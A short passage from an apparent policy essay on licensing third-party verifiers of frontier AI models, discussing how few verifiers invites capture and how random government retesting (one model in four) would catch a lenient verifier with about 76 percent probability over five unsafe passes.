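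Random assignment would work less well with few verifiers. If a country had six frontier developers and only two verifiers able to test their models, each verifier would soon know which companies it was likely to face again, and its staff might hope to work for them. The government would then have to rely more on retesting. If its laboratory retested one model in four, a verifier that passed five unsafe models would have about a 76 percent chance of being caught at least once, provided the laboratory could recognize the danger. Losing its license should then cost the verifier more than it earned by being lenient.
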